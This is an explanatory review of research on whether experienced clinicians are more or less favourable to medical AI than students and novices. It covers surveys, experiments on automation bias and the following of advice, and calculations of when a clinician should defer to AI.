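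Doctors with more than 10 years in the specialty had a more positive attitude to AI than those with less (5.76 against 5.40, out of 7). Perceived risk from AI also fell steadily with experience, from 4.58 among doctors with under 5 years to 3.51 among those with over 20.

Schulz and colleagues conclude that experienced clinicians are more likely to embrace AI, particularly when they see the risk as low. The average acceptance scores suggest that the second part of that sentence is essential:

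| | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Expected low risk | 5.01 | 5.53 |
| Expected high risk | 5.32 | 5.26 |

Among doctors who expected high risk from AI, experience made almost no difference to how willing they were to accept it. The senior doctors' greater acceptance comes entirely from the top row, where the juniors who saw little risk in AI were, surprisingly, the least willing to accept it. The researchers suggest that these juniors saw too little benefit in AI to justify the effort of learning it, but did not test this.

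The effect of experience was also small. It accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in acceptance that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 28.5% for attitude to AI. This may understate the total difference between seniors and juniors, because the analysis held attitude constant and the seniors had a more positive attitude. All four groups of doctors averaged more than 5 out of 7, so all were favourable and differed only slightly in degree.

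### How large are the differences?

Dividing each gap by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) puts these surveys on a common scale. In the table, a positive number means that the more experienced group was more favourable to AI or less threatened by it. Moldt and colleagues reported their own figures, and the others are rough calculations from published averages.

| Survey | Groups compared | What the question was about | Difference |
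|---|---|---|---|
| *Prepared Or Unprepared?* | Staff with under 10 and over 20 years | Attitude to adopting AI | −0.6 |
| Moldt and colleagues | Students and clinicians | Expected practical benefits | 0.0 |
| Schulz and colleagues | Doctors with under and over 10 years | Attitude to AI | +0.3 |
| Jussupow and colleagues | Students and physicians | Resistance to AI | +0.5 |
| Schulz and colleagues | Doctors with under and over 10 years | Expected risk | +0.5 |
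| Moldt and colleagues | Students and clinicians | Identity threat | +0.7 |

The only negative number comes from comparing working staff with each other. In the two surveys here that included students, clinicians were at least as favourable as the students on every measure. The survey by Oh and colleagues would suggest that students are more favourable, but only on one question in five.

Whether students or experienced clinicians are more favourable to medical AI depends heavily on the question. Experienced clinicians are more favourable by the widest margin when asked about threat, resistance or risk, but the results are mixed when the question is about how good AI is or whether to adopt it. A researcher could therefore find the same students more favourable than experienced clinicians by asking only "Is AI better than doctors at diagnosis?", or less favourable by asking only "Does AI threaten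 your profession?"

Seniority is also a poor guide to what an individual thinks, because most of the disagreement about AI is among people at the same career stage. Every difference in the table is smaller than one standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlap heavily. In the German survey, age, student or clinician status, previous use of AI and expectations together accounted for about 10% of the variation in identity threat.

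### What surveys cannot separate

Students differ from senior clinicians in many ways besides clinical experience, most obviously in age. Oh and colleagues found much the same pattern whether they grouped people by age or by years since licensing, which is unsurprising because most doctors qualify at a similar age.

Age alone could produce a gap that looks like an effect of expertise. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a 2026 survey of the Polish public on social media, found that average trust in AI among people who had used it for health questions was 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25–34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. Clinical expertise can't explain this difference, because these people had none. If clinicians' trust fell with age by even a fifth as much, older staff would trust AI about half a point less than younger staff, which is roughly the size of the gap in Nigeria.

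But clinicians may differ from the public here. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a 2026 interview study in Northern Ireland, cites a review by Lambert and colleagues that found no consensus on whether age affects health professionals' acceptance of AI. Schulz and colleagues expected doctors who grew up with smartphones to be more accepting of AI, but found that they were less accepting.

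Statistical adjustment does not reliably separate the effect of age from that of being a student. After Moldt and colleagues adjusted for age, students still reported more identity threat than clinicians, and age itself made no detectable difference. In the model of self-threat by Jussupow and colleagues, age made a detectable difference but being a student did not. The two models differ in other respects, but contradictory results are common when two characteristics are as closely linked as age and student status. Moldt and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot clearly separate age from professional experience.

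A single survey also can't distinguish the effect of getting older from the effect of belonging to an earlier generation. Suppose clinicians in their fifties trust AI less than students do. Thirty years of practice may have made them cautious, in which case today's students will probably become cautious too. Or they may distrust AI because they trained without it, in which case the gap will close as they retire. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, or repeat the survey as new generations qualify.

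The groups also differ in their exposure to AI. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, found three studies in which experience of using AI came before greater trust in it. Good experiences tended to raise trust and bad ones to lower it. The physicians who read about Sherlock were more familiar with such systems than the students were (2.32 against 1.75, out of 5), which may partly explain why they felt less threatened. In a survey of 223 medical professionals by Weber and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were more inclined to use it, and the strength of this link depended on how much they feared that AI would replace them. A senior doctor who likes AI may therefore do so because she has used a good tool for a year, rather than because of her decades of practice.

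Students also have no specialty yet, whereas the average for clinicians depends on which specialties took part. Among the physicians surveyed by Jussupow and colleagues, average resistance ranged from 2.70 for five psychiatrists to 3.58 for three anaesthetists, the same as the students' average. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions about either specialty, but a different mix of physicians could easily have erased the gap between physicians and students. In the Swiss survey, surgeons were significantly less supportive of AI than radiologists, so students may seem more or less favourable than clinicians depending on which of these specialties they are compared with.

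Job security may explain some of the students' anxiety. A student choosing a specialty has perhaps forty years of income at stake, while a consultant near retirement has a secure post and little time left in which to lose it to AI. If so, this anxiety depends on how many years a person has left to work rather than how many she has already worked. Doctors who qualified in their fifties would help to separate these two factors, since they have few years behind them and few ahead, but there are not many such doctors.

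Finally, the people who answer a survey may not be typical of their group. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Global cross-sectional student survey on AI in medical, dental, and veterinary education*, collected answers from 4,596 students at 192 faculties in 48 countries. The typical student had a "rather positive" attitude to AI in medicine, but the average response rate was 0.2%. The true rate was higher, because the researchers had to divide by the number of students enrolled in all subjects, but it was probably still very low. The smaller surveys have similar problems. Jussupow and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and medical groups on social media, and only 172 of the 323 people who started the German survey got far enough for the researchers to use their answers.

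Selection of this kind can create a gap where none exists. Suppose half of all students and half of all clinicians like medical AI. Suppose also that students who like it are twice as likely to answer the survey as students who don't, while clinicians' views don't affect whether they answer. Two thirds of the students in the survey will then like AI, compared with half of the clinicians. A larger sample would not remove this false difference and would make it look more certain.

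## Do experienced clinicians follow AI advice less, and does it cost them accuracy?

In about half of the studies that compared experts with other clinicians, the experts followed AI advice less. In the rest, expertise made no clear difference. Whether following the advice less makes clinicians less accurate depends mainly on whether the AI is more accurate than they are. Unlike surveys, experiments that give clinicians advice about particular cases can record how they use it and, where the correct answer is known, whether the clinician or the AI was right.

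### What the studies found overall

The broadest count comes from Jackson and colleagues' review of 45 studies, published in English between June 2013 and May 2025. Each study had at least 30 participants, all health professionals with knowledge relevant to the task, who used an AI system in an experiment or at work. The researchers also had to test whether some other factor, such as expertise, changed the participants' attitudes, actions or performance. The table shows how many studies found each result for expertise.

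| What the studies measured | Lower for experts | No clear difference | Higher for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, such as trust in the AI | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions, such as agreeing with its advice | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Improvement in performance with the AI | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The last row adds up to 17 studies, although the review's discussion gives the total as 16.

Experienced clinicians probably follow AI advice somewhat less than novices on average. None of the studies found that they followed it more, and a few should have by chance if expertise had no effect. But counting studies doesn't show how large the difference is, and it gives a study of 30 people as much weight as a study of 200.

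The review also provides little evidence about students. Of the 45 studies, 42 recruited attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) and only one recruited medical students. Only two studies took place in real clinical work, and in 12 the researchers controlled the "AI" advice. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 papers after reading them in full because they had fewer than 30 participants. They set this minimum because very small groups seldom give reliable results about differences between people. But experiments in which specialists read scans are often smaller than that, including several of the best-known ones.

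Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians as a group may already trust AI about the right amount. Experts trust it less, and they also have less to gain from it because they make fewer mistakes on their own. Many individual clinicians, however, could not reliably tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Who should give way when they disagree?

A simple calculation shows when caution is justified. Suppose that a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. An expert who is right 90% of the time chooses one, and an AI that is right 85% of the time chooses the other. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the cases that fool the expert are no more likely than any others to fool the AI. Then:

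expert right and AI wrong: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

AI right and expert wrong: 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085

chance that the expert is right = 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.085) ≈ 61%

When the expert disagrees with the AI, she should usually keep her diagnosis. But a student who is right 65% of the time has only about a 25% chance of being right when he disagrees with the same AI. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, including the results if the AI's accuracy improves to 95%.

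| Clinician's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Disagreements | Clinician right when they disagree | Correct if clinician never gives way | Correct if clinician always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 90% | 85% | 220 | 61% | 900 | 850 |
| Student, 65% | 85% | 395 | 25% | 650 | 850 |
| Expert, 90% | 95% | 140 | 32% | 900 | 950 |
| Student, 65% | 95% | 365 | 9% | 650 | 950 |

An expert who never changes her answer to match the AI's gets 50 more patients right than she would by always following the weaker AI, but 50 fewer than she would by always following the stronger one.

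In practice, the clinician's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for both. When they disagree, the more accurate one is still more likely to be right, by a wider margin than if their errors were independent, so the less accurate one should still defer. If the expert and the weaker AI are both wrong on 5% of patients, instead of the 1.5% that independence implies, the expert is right in about 67% of their disagreements.

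The calculation also uses average accuracy, but a doctor often knows more than that about a particular patient. She may be certain about one rash and guessing about the next. The best policy is then to follow the AI's advice in some cases and keep her own diagnosis in others, which can be more accurate than either the doctor or the AI working alone.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) showed clinicians the output of an image-classifying AI in several forms. With good AI support, diagnoses were more accurate than those of either the AI or the physicians alone, and the least experienced clinicians gained the most. Experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did. The researchers advised experts who are confident in a first diagnosis to ignore the AI or not use it at all. That advice was reasonable for the systems of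 2020, but it becomes worse as AI improves, unless experts' confidence is a very good guide to when they are right.

### Dermatologists who rarely gave way

A more recent study lets us check the calculation against real decisions. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They rated each image on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's answer and could then revise their rating. The researchers told them at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, and deliberately made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

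The dermatologists were right in 64% of cases before seeing any advice, and the AI was right in 79%. From these accuracies, the calculation predicts that the dermatologists would be right in about 32% of disagreements. In the published counts, they were right in 569 of 1,953, or 29%. This is slightly lower than predicted because the images that the AI got wrong were also harder for the dermatologists, who were initially right on 51% of them, compared with 67% of the others.

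In most disagreements, the dermatologists would have done better to accept the AI's answer. They followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one, or from right to wrong, in only 221 of the 1,953 cases (11%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

They also did not judge well when to follow the AI. They gave up 14% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. They did slightly better on weight of advice, relying a little more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. This finer measure also counts small shifts and cases where the doctor and the AI already agreed.

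More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI a little less and relied on it a little less. Each extra year of experience reduced the weight of advice by only about 0.001 through lower trust, so two doctors 20 years apart in experience would differ by about 0.02. This did not visibly reduce how much the more experienced dermatologists gained from the advice. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years of experience, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more than five. Both groups missed most of the possible benefit.

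Part of this result may come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the "disagreements" involved dermatologists who were undecided and may not have seen the AI's answer as contradicting theirs. Even so, the scoring seems unlikely to account for most of the 14-point gap between the dermatologists and the AI.

### When the advice is wrong

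Caution should help most when the AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested this. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

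The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) gives the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it much better than the others, but they still judged only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly. This group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, so another five could easily have scored quite differently.

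The difference between the groups could come from reading skill rather than attitudes to AI. A radiologist who reads mammograms better is more likely to notice a wrong suggestion, even if she trusts the AI as much as her junior colleague does. The first column can't rule this out, because a weak reader who copies a correct suggestion scores as well as a strong reader who works out the answer herself.

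A smaller study helps with this problem because it included readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in the vessels as an aneurysm. Without AI, the three experience groups rated between 60% and 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With the AI's false alarm, the share fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

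A difference in basic skill is a less likely explanation here because the groups started at the same level. The inexperienced readers abandoned judgements they would have made correctly on their own, which is automation bias in the strict sense. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and readings by the same person tend to be similar.

Experience does not reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. Tschandl and colleagues found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts. Dratsch and colleagues concluded the same about all three of their groups. These experiments support a narrower claim, that experienced readers are misled less often by bad advice about images in their own field.

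Wrong advice can also affect a treatment plan without affecting the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026) tested radiology trainees on breast images with misleading risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI's mistaken estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Scoring only the category would have missed most of the harm. The study had no senior group, so it can't show whether experienced radiologists would have done better.

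### Experts who changed to the wrong answer

The clearest claim that caution makes experts less accurate comes from Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, they analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Four counted as experts, based on their experience in assessing the condition and treating early cancers, and 18 as non-experts. For half of the videos, the endoscopists first gave an answer without AI and then watched again with AI.

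Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right (p = 0.042). They suggest algorithm aversion as a possible reason. The AI was right about 85% of the time on these videos. The table shows what we can infer about each group from the published counts.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
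| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 71% | 68% |
| Right with the AI | 74% | 75% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was also right | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |

The headline result depends on the bottom row, which contains only 11 decisions. The paper also reports that non-experts were more likely to make a successful correction, again with p = 0.042, but this is the same comparison, counting corrections instead of errors. When the AI was right, experts changed 21 answers, 5 of them in the wrong direction, and non-experts changed 76, 6 of them in the wrong direction. An exact test, which is safer with such small counts, gives p ≈ 0.06. Neither test accounts for the possibility that one expert made several of the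 five changes.

Algorithm aversion is also a strange explanation for these five decisions, because the expert's first answer matched the AI's and she then changed it. She may have been reacting against the AI, but she may also have noticed something misleading on a second viewing. Doctors who watch the same video twice do not always reach the same conclusion. A group that watched twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

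The third row is better evidence that caution hurt the experts' accuracy. When they were wrong and the AI was right, experts adopted its answer 28% of the time, compared with 38% for non-experts. Chance could explain this gap (p ≈ 0.16), but it is in the expected direction. The AI also raised the experts' accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, while the non-experts gained 7 and caught up. Their caution did not protect the experts from bad advice either, since both groups gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one equally often.

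About 4% of the initially correct diagnoses became incorrect (31 of 710). The paper's abstract puts this figure at 9%, but that is a share of all changed answers. The numbers of decisions also fit six experts and 16 non-experts better than the four and 18 that the paper describes.

The experts rated the system's usability higher than the non-experts did (85.6 against 73.5, out of 100), so they did not seem to dislike it. In interviews, examiners who had disregarded the AI often could not give a specific reason beyond that it did not feel right.

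### Less trust without less following

Experienced staff may trust AI less without following it less. In *An experimental machine learning study investigating the decision-making process of students* (Rainey, Villikudathil and colleagues, 2023), 67 student and 39 qualified radiographers in the UK each interpreted three X-ray examinations, with and without an AI diagnosis and heat maps, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5. Trust fell as experience rose, with a correlation of −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline.

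This correlation is suspiciously strong for a questionnaire. The paper also contradicts itself about the direction. One passage says that less experienced participants reported less trust, but a negative correlation means they reported more, as the paper's discussion correctly states.

Rainey and colleagues applied a "normalizer function" to the data before calculating the correlations, which may have inflated the figure of −0.82. One widely used function of that name rescales each person's set of numbers to the same overall size. If a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old both rated their trust at 3, their trust scores would become roughly 0.12 and 0.06, because the older person's age takes up more of the total. Trust would then seem to fall with age and experience even if everyone gave the same rating. If the researchers used this function, the −0.82 is very weak evidence about trust. Either way,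 it doesn't show whether the qualified radiographers were less likely to follow the AI.

Intensive care doctors did show a gap between opinion and behaviour. In Nagendran and colleagues' study of 86 doctors, consultants rated their likelihood of using such an AI somewhat lower than doctors in training did (2.16 against 2.55, out of 5), although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.091). Consultants were clearly less interested in seeing the AI's suggestion alongside other doctors' choices (2.39 against 2.98, p = 0.003).

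But years of experience had almost no relation to how far a doctor's dose was from the AI's. The correlation was 0.001 for fluids and −0.086 for the drug that raises blood pressure, where more experienced doctors were, if anything, very slightly closer to the AI. Experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either case. The group included 31 consultants and only 13 junior doctors, so the comparison is weakest for novices.

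This experiment also had no agreed correct dose, so it can't show whether following the AI would have helped. The same is true of *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study of treatment for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). In it, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients on a screen, three of them with AI recommendations. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

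Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, depending on how sure they were, and two took at least part of the advice every time. The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated. They might give the fluids the AI recommended but hold back the drug, or accept the treatment but not the dose.

These patterns did not follow seniority. Five of the 15 attending physicians ignored the AI, as did two of the nine less senior clinicians, and the two who trusted it most were both attendings. With so few people, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect of seniority. Many experiments would also count a clinician who accepts half of a recommendation as rejecting it. If senior clinicians partly accept recommendations more often than juniors do, such experiments will make them look more dismissive than they are.

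### Do less experienced clinicians gain more?

If novices make more mistakes and follow AI more, they should benefit more from good advice. Six studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found this larger benefit, but nine did not. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), one of the nine, is the largest test among radiologists. In it, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI.

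Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse. Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance, in percentage points, between a radiologist's estimate and the reference answer. Averaged across all findings, AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. The researchers could not predict who would benefit. Radiologists with more than six years of experience did not gain significantly more or less than the others, and neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a difference. When the researchers combined all three characteristics, the half of the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09.

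Radiologists' performance without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either, although a careless analysis would have suggested that it did, because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will look weak. On average her luck will be better in the round with AI, so she will seem to have gained from the AI even if it did nothing. Similarly, a radiologist who was lucky without AI will seem to have done worse because of it.

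Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another. The link between low skill and benefit was then not significant. When they used the same patients for both, the link was significant (p < 0.001) but largely spurious. The same problem could affect any study that sorts clinicians by their unaided scores and then reports that the weakest gained most, but sorting them by years of practice does not create it.

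The AI's accuracy did matter. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse across all findings combined and on half of the individual findings. This fits the disagreement calculation, in which the result depends as much on the AI as on the clinician. Experience could still matter at other levels, since all 140 participants were radiologists and a group of students might have gained much more.

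Two 2026 reviews also give little support to a simple rule. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (May 2026), which combined studies of three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement with AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (September 2026) found that junior doctors using AI were still less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for scan type. This comparison measures accuracy with AI, not improvement, so juniors may have gained more from the AI and still not have caught up.

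### Physicians who trusted a wrong classification

In most of these experiments, experienced clinicians could compare the advice with their own reading of an image. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested what physicians do when they have no such expertise but can see from results that the AI is wrong. The first experiment included 105 physicians with an average of 13.1 years of experience, and the second included 118 with an average of 10.6 years.

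Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

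In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of its effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 for everyone. In the second, 70% recovered whether or not they took it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug that worked (correct rating: 50)** | | |
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% |
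| Physicians' rating of its effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Drug that did nothing (correct rating: 0)** | | |
| Patients who got the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of its effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated patients according to the labels and kept believing them after seeing 60 results that contradicted them. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug was moderately effective. Vinas and colleagues measured attitudes to AI in the first experiment and found that physicians who thought well of AI were not significantly more influenced by the labels than those who didn't.

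The physicians made this mistake because they acted on the label, which left them with little evidence that it was wrong. To find out that a drug does nothing, a doctor has to see what happens to patients who don't take it. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she saw many patients recover with the drug and very few recover without it.

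These results show that bad AI advice can mislead physicians despite their medical training, but they don't show that physicians are misled as easily as other people. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, but they did not test the two groups side by side. They also did not report whether physicians with 20 years of experience did better than those with two.

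It is also unclear how much the AI itself contributed, because no group in the experiments received the same labels from a human specialist. The physicians may simply have believed what they were told about the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about a disease, especially as nobody had told the participants that the system was untested. That argument is more convincing for the first few patients than for the last few, and it doesn't explain why physicians rated a useless drug well above the midpoint of the scale.

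Experienced dermatologists gave up only 14% of their correct diagnoses of skin lesions when an AI contradicted them, but experienced doctors accepted labels about an invented disease even though evidence from 60 patients went against the labels. Doctors seem to resist AI advice when they have a firm opinion about the case, and experience gives them such opinions only within their own field.

### How better AI changes the cost of caution

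Most of these experiments used image classifiers or advice that researchers had invented. Only 3 of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues used large language models. The accuracy of an AI from 2020 is weak evidence of whether a clinician should defer to one from 2026, and the same caution loses clinicians more accuracy as the tools improve.

There are already signs that clinicians lose accuracy when they don't follow AI advice. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which a chatbot alone did better than physicians on a test of diagnostic reasoning, but giving physicians access to the chatbot did not improve their performance. They also cite two hospital studies in which clinicians rejected an AI's recommendations when these conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

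This can happen even if experienced doctors are no more prejudiced than novices. An expert who learned to trust her own judgement over an 85%-accurate tool was right to do so. If its replacement is 95% accurate and she still trusts her own judgement over it, she will be wrong in about two thirds of their disagreements, and she may not be able to tell unless someone shows her the results.

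## Why might experience lower a clinician's opinion of AI advice?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why experienced clinicians might think less of AI advice than novices do. Some of these would make an expert's opinion of a tool less accurate, and others more accurate. Much of the evidence comes from students, forecasters and online workers, so it applies more to how people in general treat advice than to the effect of years in clinical practice.

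### Seeing your own reasons but not the adviser's

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia knows her reasons, such as the patient's cough and a shadow on the X-ray. If a colleague or an AI suggests something else, she often sees only the conclusion, so her own view seems better supported even if the adviser had equally good reasons. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the result egocentric discounting, meaning that people give advice less weight than their own opinion.

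Knowledge should strengthen this effect, because people who know more can recall more evidence for their own view. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) tested this on 30 undergraduates, who estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's estimate and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

The average weight of advice was 0.27, so the students moved about a quarter of the way towards the advice. The half whose first estimates were more accurate gave it a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. In a second study, with 48 students, the gap was widest when the advice was far from the student's first estimate. In those cases, the more knowledgeable students gave the advice a weight of 0.17 and reduced their errors by 6%, while the others gave it 0.49 and reduced their errors by 27%.

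This doesn't prove that the knowledgeable students were more biased, because they had less to gain. If two people's errors are independent, and neither person tends to guess too early or too late, the best weight is roughly:

best weight of advice = own error² ÷ (own error² + adviser's error²)

In the first study, the average error was 46 years for the more accurate half, 66 years for the other half and 50 years for the advisers. The best weights to give the advice were therefore about 0.46 and 0.64, and both groups gave it too little weight by a similar amount (0.26 and 0.31). These figures are approximate, since Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was somewhat lower, at 0.44. But they suggest that people who know more can discount advice more heavily without being less reasonable.

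If people discount advice because they have access to their own reasons, they should not discount it before they have formed an opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this with estimates of the calories in foods. According to the summary in *Decision-making for a social world*, participants who could not first form their own estimate weighed other people's opinions without bias, and were more accurate than those who could. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends discounting, arguing that trusting others too readily can be harmful outside the laboratory.

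Clinicians underweight advice too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved towards its predictions, but not far enough, and on average their accuracy did not improve. Yu and colleagues later used data from the same experiment.

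None of the radiologists received the same predictions from a human, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have discounted a colleague's predictions. Egocentric discounting predicts that they would, and therefore can't explain why radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

Experience may also make clinicians more confident, whether or not they can recall particular reasons for an answer. Confident people are likely to take less advice from any source, human or AI, which makes them less accurate if they are less skilled than they think.

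The best-known evidence comes from Logg and colleagues, who compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether the UK would formally begin leaving the EU by mid-2017. They then saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and could revise their answers.

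The public gave more weight to the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was algorithmic, and Logg and colleagues concluded that ignoring the algorithm had hurt the professionals' accuracy.

That conclusion depends on only three events, and the advice about them was not very good. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on the UK, but 1.55 on the cyber sanctions, because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened. It averaged about 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 a person would have scored by answering 50% every time. The professionals were clearly less willing to take advice, but the evidence that this made them less accurate is weaker.

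The two groups differed in more than expertise, since all but three of the professionals were men and the professionals were seven years older on average. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study that more closely parallels the comparison between clinicians and students. In that study, experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about jury verdicts.

Other experiments link the effect more directly to confidence. *Decision-making for a social world* summarises one in which people working in pairs made better first estimates than people working alone, but gave less weight to advice from their peers. The pairs' greater confidence fully explained why they gave the advice less weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes research in which AI helped less able participants most, but how much it helped people of equal ability depended on whether they judged their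 own ability correctly.

The evidence on clinicians is less simple. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, but less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Some of this pattern could be chance variation between two readings of the same film. If the effect is real, radiologists gave the AI too much weight in the cases where they had been confident.

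Juniors' lack of confidence could also explain a gap between them and seniors. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), clinicians discussed software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, and several worried that junior colleagues would not feel able to overrule it. If juniors accept advice they privately doubt, experienced clinicians will look sceptical by comparison even if their own trust is about right.

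### Noticing more mistakes

An expert may have a lower opinion of an AI tool because she catches errors that a novice misses. Suppose the AI reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 150 wrong. If their mistakes are independent of the AI's, an expert who reads 90% of X-rays correctly will get 135 of those 150 right, and a student who reads 65% correctly will get about 98 right. The expert's lower rating would be better informed because it reflects more of the AI's actual errors.

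But the student will also disagree with the AI on about 298 films where the AI is right, compared with 85 for the expert. If both blamed the AI for every disagreement, the student would count 395 mistakes and the expert only 220, so the student would rate the AI lower. Noticing more of the AI's mistakes therefore makes experts the harsher judges only if novices tend to blame themselves, not the AI, when they disagree with it.

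Some novices seem to assume this. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers with a simulated AI for treating injured children. One surgical resident admitted having no idea how accurate such a system would be, but said, "I assume the AI was trained on the best standard".

If this explanation is right, experts should rate wrong advice much lower than novices do, and right advice about the same. The 2021 X-ray experiment partly supports this, since wrong advice lowered radiologists' ratings more than other physicians'. But radiologists' preference for advice labeled as human was about equally strong whether the advice was right or wrong, so better error detection does not explain that preference.

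Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. An expert who correctly notices one serious error may therefore distrust an AI tool for longer than the tool's overall record justifies.

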